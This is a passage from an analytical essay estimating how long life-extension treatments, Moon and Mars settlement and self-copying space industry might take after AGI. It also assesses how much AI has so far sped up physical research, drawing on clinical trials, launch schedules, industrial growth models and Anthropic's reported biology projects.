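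Slow trials also limit how often researchers can try again. If they need three attempts in a row, one-year trials take three years and seven-year trials take 21. Changes in the law could save some of that time. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notification to the regulator. According to industry leaders whom Teslo interviewed, patients there start treatment about twice as fast as in the United States.

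### Ways to avoid waiting for deaths

Trials would be much faster if researchers could use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Surrogates also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites 2015 research on blood cancers, where about 92% of US approvals use quick surrogates. Those cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours, where only about half of approvals do.

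The best-known candidate measures of ageing are clocks that estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA. Some of them predict fairly well which of two people of the same age will die first. But a drug that lowers a clock's reading won't necessarily lengthen life. In the late 1980s, American doctors tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of death after a heart attack. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them were more likely to die than those who didn't.

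Amodei thinks a reliable biomarker of ageing might be the most important thing researchers lack. It would have to remain accurate even when developers designed drugs to improve patients' readings. Qualifying bone density as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process. AI could help combine and analyse such data. But to show that changing a biomarker of ageing changes lifespan, researchers need at least one treatment that does both, and a trial long enough to prove it. They will therefore have to test the first treatment without a fully tested biomarker.

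Researchers can also test whether a drug delays several diseases of old age. TAME, a proposed American trial of the diabetes drug metformin, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and count deaths and new cases of heart disease, cancer and dementia. Most old people die of these diseases, so delaying all of them would be good evidence that the drug adds a few years of life. It would be weaker evidence about survival past 100, when people might die of other causes.

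Studies of short-lived animals can produce results within a few years, but those results are often misleading for humans. Rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, lengthens the lives of mice. Amodei mentions drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. Chinen considers rapamycin the best result so far, yet expects it to give humans less than ten extra healthy years. Even monkey studies can be inconclusive. Two American groups kept rhesus monkeys on restricted diets, which lengthen life in many rodents, for more than twenty years. Only one group found that the monkeys lived longer.

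Simulation could in principle remove the wait. McCarty describes efforts to build a "virtual cell", a computer model on which biologists could run experiments, but thinks building one will first require much better measurements of real cells. Chinen recalls an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted a full cell simulation within five years, though Chinen couldn't find it. Chinen says he would become more optimistic if a model could predict what a new drug does to the molecules in a living body. A simulated worm could follow, and researchers might use it to find out how to stop ageing.

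A simulation of human ageing would need to include every important kind of damage, including kinds that appear only after age 100 and that nobody has measured yet. The most realistic plan for the first treatments is to choose candidates using simulations and animal tests, win approval by showing that they delay disease, and keep tracking deaths among the people who take them.

### Longevity escape velocity

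Aubrey de Grey, a biological theorist, coined the phrase "longevity escape velocity" in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). The idea is that people need only live until the next treatment, which might keep them alive for the one after that.

Suppose three treatments arrive 5, 15 and 30 years after AGI and add 5, 15 and 30 years of life, respectively. The table shows how many years after AGI three people would die, assuming their life expectancies are exact.

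| Age when AGI arrives | No treatments | All three treatments | Second and third treatments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Year 20 | Year 70 | Year 65 |
| 75 | Year 12 | Year 62 | Year 12 |
| 90 | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 |

Without the first treatment, which is the weakest, the 75-year-old would die in year 12, three years before the second treatment, and lose fifty years of life. The five years it adds keep her alive to receive the second. A treatment that adds decades arrives only in year 30, so the gap for society is 30 years, but her own wait effectively ends in year 5, although she can't know this at the time.

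In this example, medicine adds 50 years of life in 30 calendar years, or about 1.7 years per calendar year. Escape velocity requires at least one year per calendar year. At ten times the 20th-century pace for 65-year-olds, medicine would add only about 0.6 years per calendar year. If the gains were as large at every later age, someone with 20 years left would live for another 50 years but would still die of old age.

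The example also assumes that the effects of different treatments add up and that very old people benefit as much as younger people. A drug that only slowed ageing would do little for a 90-year-old, who would need a treatment that repaired existing damage. Amodei himself says there is no guarantee that escape velocity is biologically possible.

### Human trials in 2025 and 2026

The most ambitious treatment now in human trials is partial reprogramming. Two decades ago, Shinya Yamanaka discovered how to return adult cells to a state like that of embryonic cells. Full reprogramming removes a cell's specialisation and can cause tumours, so researchers try to stop the process early, when the cell is younger in some respects but still does its job.

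In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the Boston company Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of this method (Longevity.Technology, *FDA clears first human trial of epigenetic reprogramming therapy*). The agency approved only the trial, though the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *As billionaires chase immortality, this startup cofounded by a Harvard genetics professor* (2026) calls this "FDA approval". On 9 June, Life Biosciences (2026) announced that the first participant had received the treatment, ER-100, which uses three of Yamanaka's factors to restore younger patterns of gene activity in the eye.

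The participants have glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. The trial mainly tests safety and also measures their vision, so it can't show whether anyone will live longer. The eye is also a much easier target than the whole body, where a treatment would have to reach a vast number of cells in different organs without causing cancer. The first results should come between late 2026 and early 2027, according to the website Live in the Future. The site lists two better-known reprogramming companies, Altos Labs and NewLimit, as still at the preclinical stage, even though Altos has raised $3 billion. A third, Retro Biosciences, has a drug in a Phase 1 trial in Australia, but it is meant to help cells clear their waste, not to reprogramme them.

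Trials of older drugs have produced modest results. PEARL, an American trial published in 2025, tested low weekly doses of rapamycin for 48 weeks. The drug did not change the main outcome, the amount of fat around the internal organs, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. Like the ER-100 trial, PEARL was far too short to show an effect on lifespan.

### A range for therapy, proof and access

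The table gives rough ranges as of October 2026, assuming that AGI soon becomes as capable as the "powerful AI" Amodei describes, that a treatment that adds twenty healthy years is biologically possible, and that governments allow trials of it.

| Milestone | Years after AGI |
|---|---|
| Doctors can prescribe a treatment that will turn out to add at least 20 healthy years | 5 to 25 |
| A trial shows that it greatly reduces deaths among old people | 7 to 35 |
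| The first patients have lived long enough to prove the 20 years | 25 to 45 |
| Most adults in rich countries can get it | 10 to 40 |

The first range allows 3 to 10 years to find a good candidate and 2 to 8 years for trials, plus another seven years if the first candidate fails. The low end requires a candidate that works the first time and an effect large enough for short trials. Arrival 10 to 15 years after AGI seems more likely, which is later than Amodei expects. The Metaculus forecast of a 65% chance that treatment will be widely available within five years of AGI looks too high, unless AGI arrives late enough for ordinary research to have already made most of the progress needed.

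Treatments could easily become widely available before anyone has proved that they extend life. If regulators approved a treatment for heart failure, and people who took it also appeared biologically younger on aging clocks, many healthy 70-year-olds would ask for it at once, because they could die during the twenty years it would take to get proof. Some of them would be taking a treatment that later turned out not to extend life.

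Access will also depend on the type of treatment. Factories can make a pill cheaply once its patents expire, while a therapy tailored to each patient could remain expensive for decades. The richest Americans already live about twelve years longer than the poorest, according to The New Yorker. Amodei told Patel he expects markets to deliver new treatments fairly well in rich countries, except in places such as rural Mississippi, but worries more about the developing world.

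## Industrial and physical limits on space settlement

The speed of space settlement depends mainly on how fast factories can build more factories, and then on how long settlers take to show that they can live without cargo from Earth. Trials of life-extending drugs are instead limited by how long people take to age. Robots could start some industry on the Moon within ten years of AGI, but a human settlement that doesn't need Earth would probably take at least thirty.

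Space settlement could mean any of four end points, which could arrive many decades apart. The table gives a rough gap for each as of November 2026, assuming AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments or companies keep paying for space projects.

| End point | Test of arrival | Main limit | Rough gap after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic industry off Earth | Machines make most of the mass of new machines from local material | Robots that can run and repair factories | 5 to 50 years |
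| Human outpost | People are always present but depend on cargo from Earth | Rockets, landers and money | Slightly negative to 20 years |
| Self-sustaining human settlement | Ten years of running and growing without cargo | Closed life support and a complete industry | 30 years to over a century |
| Probes to other stars | Launch of the first probe that can copy itself on arrival | A very light self-copying machine | 20 years to several centuries |

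### Planned missions to the Moon and Mars

NASA plans to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 on Artemis IV. Infobae's *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia* (2026) repeated that date on 10 November 2026. The Artemis II crew flew round the Moon in April 2026 without landing. Artemis III should follow in mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). The Artemis III crew will spend two weeks in Earth orbit and practise docking with test versions of two landers, SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon.

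NASA's target date for landing astronauts on the Moon has slipped repeatedly, with IFLScience listing earlier targets of 2024, 2025, 2026 and mid-2027. In February 2026, NASA turned Artemis III into a docking test and moved the landing to 2028. In 2019, NASA promised a landing by the end of 2024, less than six years away. The current target is about two years away, so the wait has shrunk by less than four years in almost eight. At that rate, astronauts would land in about 2031. China aims to land astronauts there by 2030, according to Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026).

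Much of the equipment is still untested. Starship reached orbit for the first time in September 2026, but SpaceX has yet to transfer fuel between two ships in orbit (Jones 2026, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*). The lunar version can't leave Earth orbit without refueling there. SpaceX expects to try a transfer in early 2027 and to land an uncrewed ship on the Moon late that year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA*. Spacesuits could also cause delays. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* reports that NASA's inspector general thinks they may not be ready until 2031, though their maker, Axiom, still expects to have them ready for 2028.

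SpaceX's dates for Mars have slipped too. In 2017 Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, aimed to send people in 2024. He later gave even odds of an uncrewed flight by the end of 2026, with crewed landings from 2029, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk prépare le vol le plus important de Starship* (2026). The trip takes the least fuel during a window of about a month that opens every 26 months. Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) puts the latest window in November 2026, which is too early for Starship because it needs refuelling in orbit. The next opens around the start of 2029. A crew that waited for one uncrewed Starship to land safely couldn't leave until early 2031. The Metaculus median for the first landing is January 2044, which leaves room for several more delays.

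If AGI arrives in late 2030, people may already have returned to the Moon, and an outpost could follow with little help from AI. But an outpost wouldn't end humanity's dependence on Earth any more than the International Space Station has.

### Launch capacity and travel time

Musk has long said that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million tonnes of cargo. At 100 tonnes per Starship, that means 10,000 landings. If each ship needed ten tanker flights to fill its tanks, the total would be 110,000 launches. Spread over twenty years, that is 5,500 launches a year, compared with just over 300 a year worldwide now.

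An eighteenfold increase would take just over four doublings, so launch capacity need not delay settlement for long if AGI makes manufacturing grow quickly. Distance is harder to overcome. A flight to the Moon takes about three days, while one to Mars usually takes six to nine months. A more powerful ship could get there faster or leave outside the usual window, but it would need much more fuel.

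Mars launch windows also limit how often engineers can learn from their mistakes. Suppose it takes five attempts to get a robotic mine working on Mars, with one launch per window and an eight-month flight. The fifth mine would land more than nine years after the first left Earth, even if AI redesigned the equipment overnight each time. For a mine on the Moon, the next attempt could launch as soon as the equipment was ready.

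Radio signals reach the Moon in 1.3 seconds, so an AI in a data centre on Earth could operate robots on the lunar surface, and a person could take over when the AI got stuck. Signals take between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so robots there would need to carry their own AI. The first robotic industry off Earth will therefore probably be on the Moon.

### Life support, radiation and children

Astronauts on the International Space Station recover about 98% of their water but only about half of the oxygen in the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Nearly all their food comes from Earth. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona, to test whether plants could supply their air and food. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. Over sixteen months, oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers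 had to pump more in.

AI could probably design a better system, and robots could build dozens of versions at once. It would still take ten years to show that one of them can run for ten years. Some faults, such as the slow build-up of a plant disease or a toxic chemical, might appear only near the end.

Radiation is a more serious problem for people travelling to Mars than for those settled there. Based on measurements that NASA's Curiosity rover made on its way to Mars, a year-long round trip would expose an astronaut to about 0.66 sieverts. Five hundred days on the surface would add about 0.3. The total is well over the 0.6 sieverts that NASA allows an astronaut over a career, and would raise the risk of dying of cancer by about five percentage points. Settlers could avoid most of the surface dose by living under a few metres of soil, which robots could pile up before the settlers arrived.

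A self-sustaining settlement also needs children, and nobody knows whether they would grow up healthy in the weak gravity of the Moon or Mars. Animal experiments could reveal the worst problems early. But the first child born there would take about eighteen years to reach adulthood, and more intelligence wouldn't speed that up.

### Factories that copy themselves

Shipping everything from Earth would be slow, so most plans for large settlements depend on factories that can build more factories. Their *doubling time* is the time they take to double their total capacity. If a factory starts with capacity *N*₀ and doubles every *T* years, its capacity after *t* years is:

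*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Suppose one Starship delivers a 100-tonne seed factory to the Moon, and the target is a million tonnes of machinery, a 10,000-fold increase that takes 13.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, the factory reaches 6,400 tonnes after six years, less than 1% of the target. It passes 100,000 tonnes in the tenth year and a million in the fourteenth. Starting with ten ships instead of one would save only 3.3 years, so the doubling time matters far more than the size of the seed.

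The best evidence on doubling times comes from industry on Earth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He estimates that if robots did all the work and industry put its output into more machines, the economy could double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to consumers instead, the doubling time would be 20 months. Growth is slower today partly because new factories need workers, which factories can't make.

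Binder expects a build-out of several years after AGI arrives before this growth begins, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The timeline in *AI 2027*, in which settlement starts two or three years after AGI, therefore looks too fast.

Binder assumes no new technology, so growth could also be faster. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill at Forethought, discusses the case for doubling times as short as a week. It describes an expansion in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that copy themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom. The table applies different doubling times to the lunar factory.

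| Doubling time | Growth from 100 tonnes to a million tonnes |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 months |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 2 years | 27 years |
| 5 years | 66 years |

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables record how much steel a carmaker buys but not whether a robot could do every job in the car plant.

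A lunar factory would probably also double more slowly than one on Earth. It couldn't buy parts from 402 nearby industries, the lunar night lasts two weeks, and the soil contains very little carbon or nitrogen, which many plastics and lubricants need. Importing the parts that are hardest to make would help a lot at first. Bringing 5% of the million tonnes from Earth, mostly as computer chips and other complex parts, would take 500 Starship loads. Robotic industry could therefore arrive long before it was fully independent, but a self-sustaining settlement would eventually have to make the last 5% itself.

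### When AI could manage without humans

*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, discusses how soon "self-sufficient AI" could exist on Earth. The term means AI systems that control enough mines, power plants, chip factories and robots to keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

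Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their brains. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make those bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have a delicate sense of touch and human bodies can work for decades, while a robot that needs factory repairs every week isn't worth buying. Even after somebody builds a good prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce the hundred million or billion cheap, reliable robots that would be needed. Six years ago he wrote about small delivery robots that worked well and seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't done so.

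The second disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also expects future AI to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. A superintelligence might even make ordinary robots unnecessary by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, though Lee thinks inventing them could take decades.

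Lee's argument about the last few tasks is especially important for space. He expects robots to do 95–99% of many jobs while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or repairing it. Binder's answer is a good one for Earth. If humans had to handle one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. A lunar factory has no such reserve. People on Earth could operate some of its robots remotely, but they couldn't replace worn-out elbow joints by hand.

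Cotra and Lee both name developments that would change their minds. Cotra wants graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoid robots companies make each year. She would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants someone to track how many people are needed to keep today's AI running, which she guesses is tens of millions, and whether that number falls. Lee would watch the number, price and repairability of humanoid robots. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought very few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still doing essential work.

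Cotra and Lee count from 2026, so the gap depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in late 2030, Cotra's date of 2036 implies a gap of about five years, and Lee's date of 2076 implies about 45. In the conversation, Cotra recalls Lee writing that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years but too few bodies to use them, so a gap of forty years would fit his views. Some lunar industry could come earlier than either date, because it could still import chips and use human operators.

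### From Mercury to other galaxies

Exponential growth explains how a small industry could eventually take apart a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation might start colonising every galaxy it could reach. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, and weren't forecasting what would follow AGI. Their plan has five steps:

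1. Robots build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A tenth of the energy throws rock into space, and the rest goes on processing it or is lost.
3. Over five years, machines turn the rock into mirrors and generators in orbit round the Sun, which beam power back to Mercury.
4. The extra power speeds up the mining, until Mercury is gone after 31 years.
5. The finished swarm of collectors powers electromagnetic launchers, which fire self-copying probes at other galaxies.

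Most of Mercury is removed in the last four years of mining. Since each load of rock takes five years to become working collectors, the swarm wouldn't be complete until about year 36. Its area would then be 42 quadrillion times that of the first solar array. That growth requires 55 doublings, or one every eight months on average, which is faster than Binder's estimate for an economy on Earth. The swarm would take 55 years at one doubling a year, and about 275 at one every five years.

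The calculation also starts with a large array, which supplies about three gigawatts on these figures. A tenth of that power would lift roughly a million tonnes of rock a year. Apart from the five-year delay, energy is the only limit on growth in the calculation, so diggers, launchers and refineries must multiply as fast as the mirrors. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this by assuming that humans will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that any task a person can perform can be automated. They expect AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia.

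"Eternity in Six Hours" is named for the time a finished Dyson swarm would have to run to launch the fusion-powered probes. Launching them would take 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, about two billion times the energy humanity now uses in a year. Launch times depend on the rocket each probe uses to slow down and on the mass of the self-copying machine it carries.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram machine | Launch time, 500-tonne machine |
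|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg base the 30-gram figure on acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can grow into trees that make more acorns. They allow thirty grams for a machine with AI and small robotic arms. The 500-tonne figure comes from a detailed 1980 design for a machine that would take 500 years to copy itself. Nobody has built either machine, and the launch would take hours with the lighter one and millennia with the heavier one.

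A first probe to a nearby star wouldn't need the swarm. Launching one fission-powered probe with a 30-gram machine at half the speed of light would take about as much energy as humanity uses in eighteen months. A fast-growing industry might be able to spare that much within a few decades of AGI. The probe would reach the nearest star in about eight and a half years, and no ship could get there in less than four.

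### Why robots would settle first, and how uploads could follow

Robots need no life support, engineers can switch them off for the journey, and losing half of them in a crash would delay the project but kill no one. Once they had a working factory, they could also multiply much faster than people. A human population growing at 3% a year, which is very fast by historical standards, doubles every 23 years. At that rate, a thousand settlers would need more than two centuries to reach a million through births alone, while a thousand robots that doubled in number every year would need ten years.

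Human settlement also depends on industry that robots would have to build first. Suppose the build-out on Earth takes five years after AGI, a seed factory grows to a million tonnes in another thirteen, and the settlers then go ten years without cargo. The total is 28 years, assuming no failures and no shortage of money. If the factory took two years to double in size, the total would be 42 years. During that time, AI systems could be running mines and factories on several worlds while almost every human still lived on Earth.

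Uploads could shorten the delay, since they wouldn't need farms, breathable air or eighteen years to grow up. This would matter most on journeys to other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. Hein, an aerospace engineer writing on the website Centauri Dreams, proposes sending self-copying robots ahead to build a colony and a receiver. People could then follow as data, carried by a lightweight spacecraft or sent by laser, and live as emulations or in newly grown bodies.

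He estimates that sending one brain in molecular detail would take between an hour and ten years, but his own figures give about six minutes to one year, at a data rate far beyond that of any present link. For Mars, shipping a disk might be as quick. Binder's emulation memo estimates that a person's brain wiring amounts to two petabytes. At that size, sending it over a link of one gigabit per second would take about six months.

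The first uploads would be hard to house in space, though. The 20,000 chips that Binder expects one emulation to need would weigh more than 300 tonnes in today's servers and use about 14 megawatts. By comparison, the International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes and houses seven people. If the hardware for one emulation became half as heavy every two years, it would weigh about ten tonnes after 10 years and a third of a tonne after 20. Uploads would then be far easier to settle in space than biological people, especially if robots had already built the power plants. But they might not want to go, and Hein cites the space historians Launius and McCurdy, who doubt that a civilisation of such altered humans would necessarily care about travelling to the stars.

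## How much AI has sped up physical research so far

AI has made some individual research tasks tens or even thousands of times faster, but nobody has shown that it makes a whole programme of physical research even twice as fast. The speed-up factor in the gap formula depends on whole programmes. Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up for biology, and his company, Anthropic, wants to shorten the entire life sciences research timeline by the same factor, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big*.

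### Research on computers

AI should help most with AI research itself, where almost all the work happens on computers and researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. Even there, the overall gain seems modest. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 did not reach the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI and was not close to replacing its research staff. In September, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold acceleration of its own research that it could attribute to AI.

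Figures for individual workers are much higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes several. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic put the figure for its model Claude Mythos Preview at about four times. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

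Amdahl's law explains how both sets of figures could be right. If coding were half of a researcher's job and AI made it four times faster, the whole job would be only 1.6 times faster. Anthropic ran into this problem when Claude wrote more code and human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025, the evaluation group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, but programmers using better ones may still misjudge their own speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions this difficulty when assessing Anthropic's staff survey. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that benchmarks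 can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development either. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is too weak to measure or forecast it.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. In their model, it can if:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is how strongly the efficiency of AI algorithms responds to research effort, which they put at about 1. *e* is the proportional rise in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models. *c* is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, roughly 6.5. For the product *r* × *e* × *c* to reach 1, each point must raise productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents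 arrived, which gives a product of about 0.6.

On that estimate, AI progress would slow if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The estimate also relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Even if AI did begin to accelerate itself, it might improve only at narrow skills, such as making AI software more efficient, which would be of little help to biologists.

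### A randomized trial with beginners

The best experimental evidence from a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete standard virology tasks without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The main test was whether a participant could keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus.

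Only nine people managed all three, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

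The results for individual tasks were somewhat better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Assembling DNA went less well because the models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The gap formula needs a ratio of times, so this ratio of success rates can't be used in it directly.

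The trial is weak evidence of how much AI would help an expert team. Hong and colleagues note that a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while an expert can discard bad suggestions and use good ones. Beginners also had to learn to handle equipment, which experts can already do, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But experts also know much of what a model could tell them, so their gains could be smaller in some tasks. Later models make fewer mistakes than those tested, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

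### Two disputed discoveries

Anthropic set up a biology group in the spring of 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that AI agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, with only high-level direction from its scientists. The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for them and chose 20 for a closer look. Anthropic says this work would take an expert weeks or months.

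If an expert would have taken between three weeks and three months, the search was about 24 to 100 times faster in calendar time. But 950 agents working for 21 hours adds up to about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. The speed came from dividing the search among many agents, which is easy with a database and much harder with a series of experiments that depend on one another.

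Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had already been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had shared drafts of his unpublished work with Claude, and that a 2023 patent filing covering the enzymes lists him as a co-inventor. Another scientist in the field said many people knew about these systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description and that Claude was not trained on users' conversations.

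Mestre admits that he can't prove Anthropic used his work. He told CNN that he now thinks it more likely that people guided the agents more than the company's description suggests (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, carried by Scripps News). If he is right, the 21-hour figure makes AI seem faster at finding something new than it is.

Even if Anthropic is right, finding the enzymes was probably the quick part. Mestre came across them in 2022 and was still studying them in 2026. Anthropic doesn't yet know what the enzymes do, and its human scientists run all the experiments.

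A second project, announced in November, included more laboratory work. Animal cells contain thousands of vaults, hollow protein shells whose purpose is unknown. Anthropic's scientists used Claude to search 15 billion predicted proteins for similar shells in simpler organisms. They put 44 candidate genes into bacteria, and seven produced particles that looked like vaults. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives Anthropic's figures for the time saved. With Claude's help, the scientists cut the time needed to purify vaults from three days to 90 minutes. Claude also built a structural model from microscope images in 34 hours, a task that normally takes several weeks.

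The purification figure is more relevant to the three technologies than the other figures because it concerns a physical step. The scientists found a quicker procedure, although the chemistry itself didn't get faster, which supports Trammell's point that apparently fixed delays can shrink. But some of Claude's ideas led to useless experiments. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and recently joined the project as an adviser, finds it hard to separate Claude's contribution from that of Anthropic's money, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Mestre has questioned the originality of this work too, and Anthropic denies that his research influenced it.

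### Time saved in drug development and automated laboratories

Greatly speeding up one stage of a project can make almost no difference to how long the whole project takes. Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, relays a claim that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the writing of clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, which is about 10,000 times faster. But a new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so even if the writing had delayed the drug by the full ten weeks, eliminating that delay would shorten development by less than 2%.

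Insilico Medicine uses AI to design drugs. The table compares the company's own figures for several stages, including choosing a drug candidate.

| Stage | Usual time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching gene databases for unusual enzymes | Weeks to months | 21 hours |
| Purifying vault particles | 3 days | 90 minutes |
| Building a structural model of a vault | Several weeks | 34 hours |
| Choosing a drug candidate for animal safety tests | 2.5 to 4 years | About 13 months |
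| Writing clinical study documents | Over 10 weeks | 10 minutes |
| Making and testing a newly designed protein | Weeks | Weeks |

The last row comes from work on binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, over 20% of Claude's designs stuck to their targets, compared with the 10–15% that the company says is typical in the field. The rate for a single target ranged from 0% to 90%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing a binder from scratch used to take months, and that two outside firms made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks. If design once took three months, and making and testing the proteins takes four weeks, instant design would make the whole process about four times faster. This is a favourable case, because a binder needs only one short test to show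 whether it works.

Drugs take far longer to test. Insilico used AI both to choose the biological target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. The drug reached human trials within about two and a half years, but the next three and a half years covered only early trials. The results, published in June 2025, came from 71 patients treated for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some.

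If AI saved two years at the start of a 12-year programme, the programme would finish 1.2 times as fast. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life science work, told Tech Brew (2025) that it was "too early to call it" because the first AI-designed drugs were only entering early trials. He added that even with perfect design tools, about 90 more steps would remain before a drug reached patients.

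AI might also choose drugs that fail less often. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about average. They calculate that if these rates held, the share of drugs that get through all the trials could roughly double. Companies would then need about half as many attempts for each success, but the trials would be no shorter, as in Teslo's osteoporosis example.

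Automated laboratories could speed up the physical work. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days while searching for a better catalyst. A robot that runs day and night works about four times as many hours as a person on a 40-hour week, so it could plausibly make work limited by human hands four times faster, even if it is no quicker at each step.

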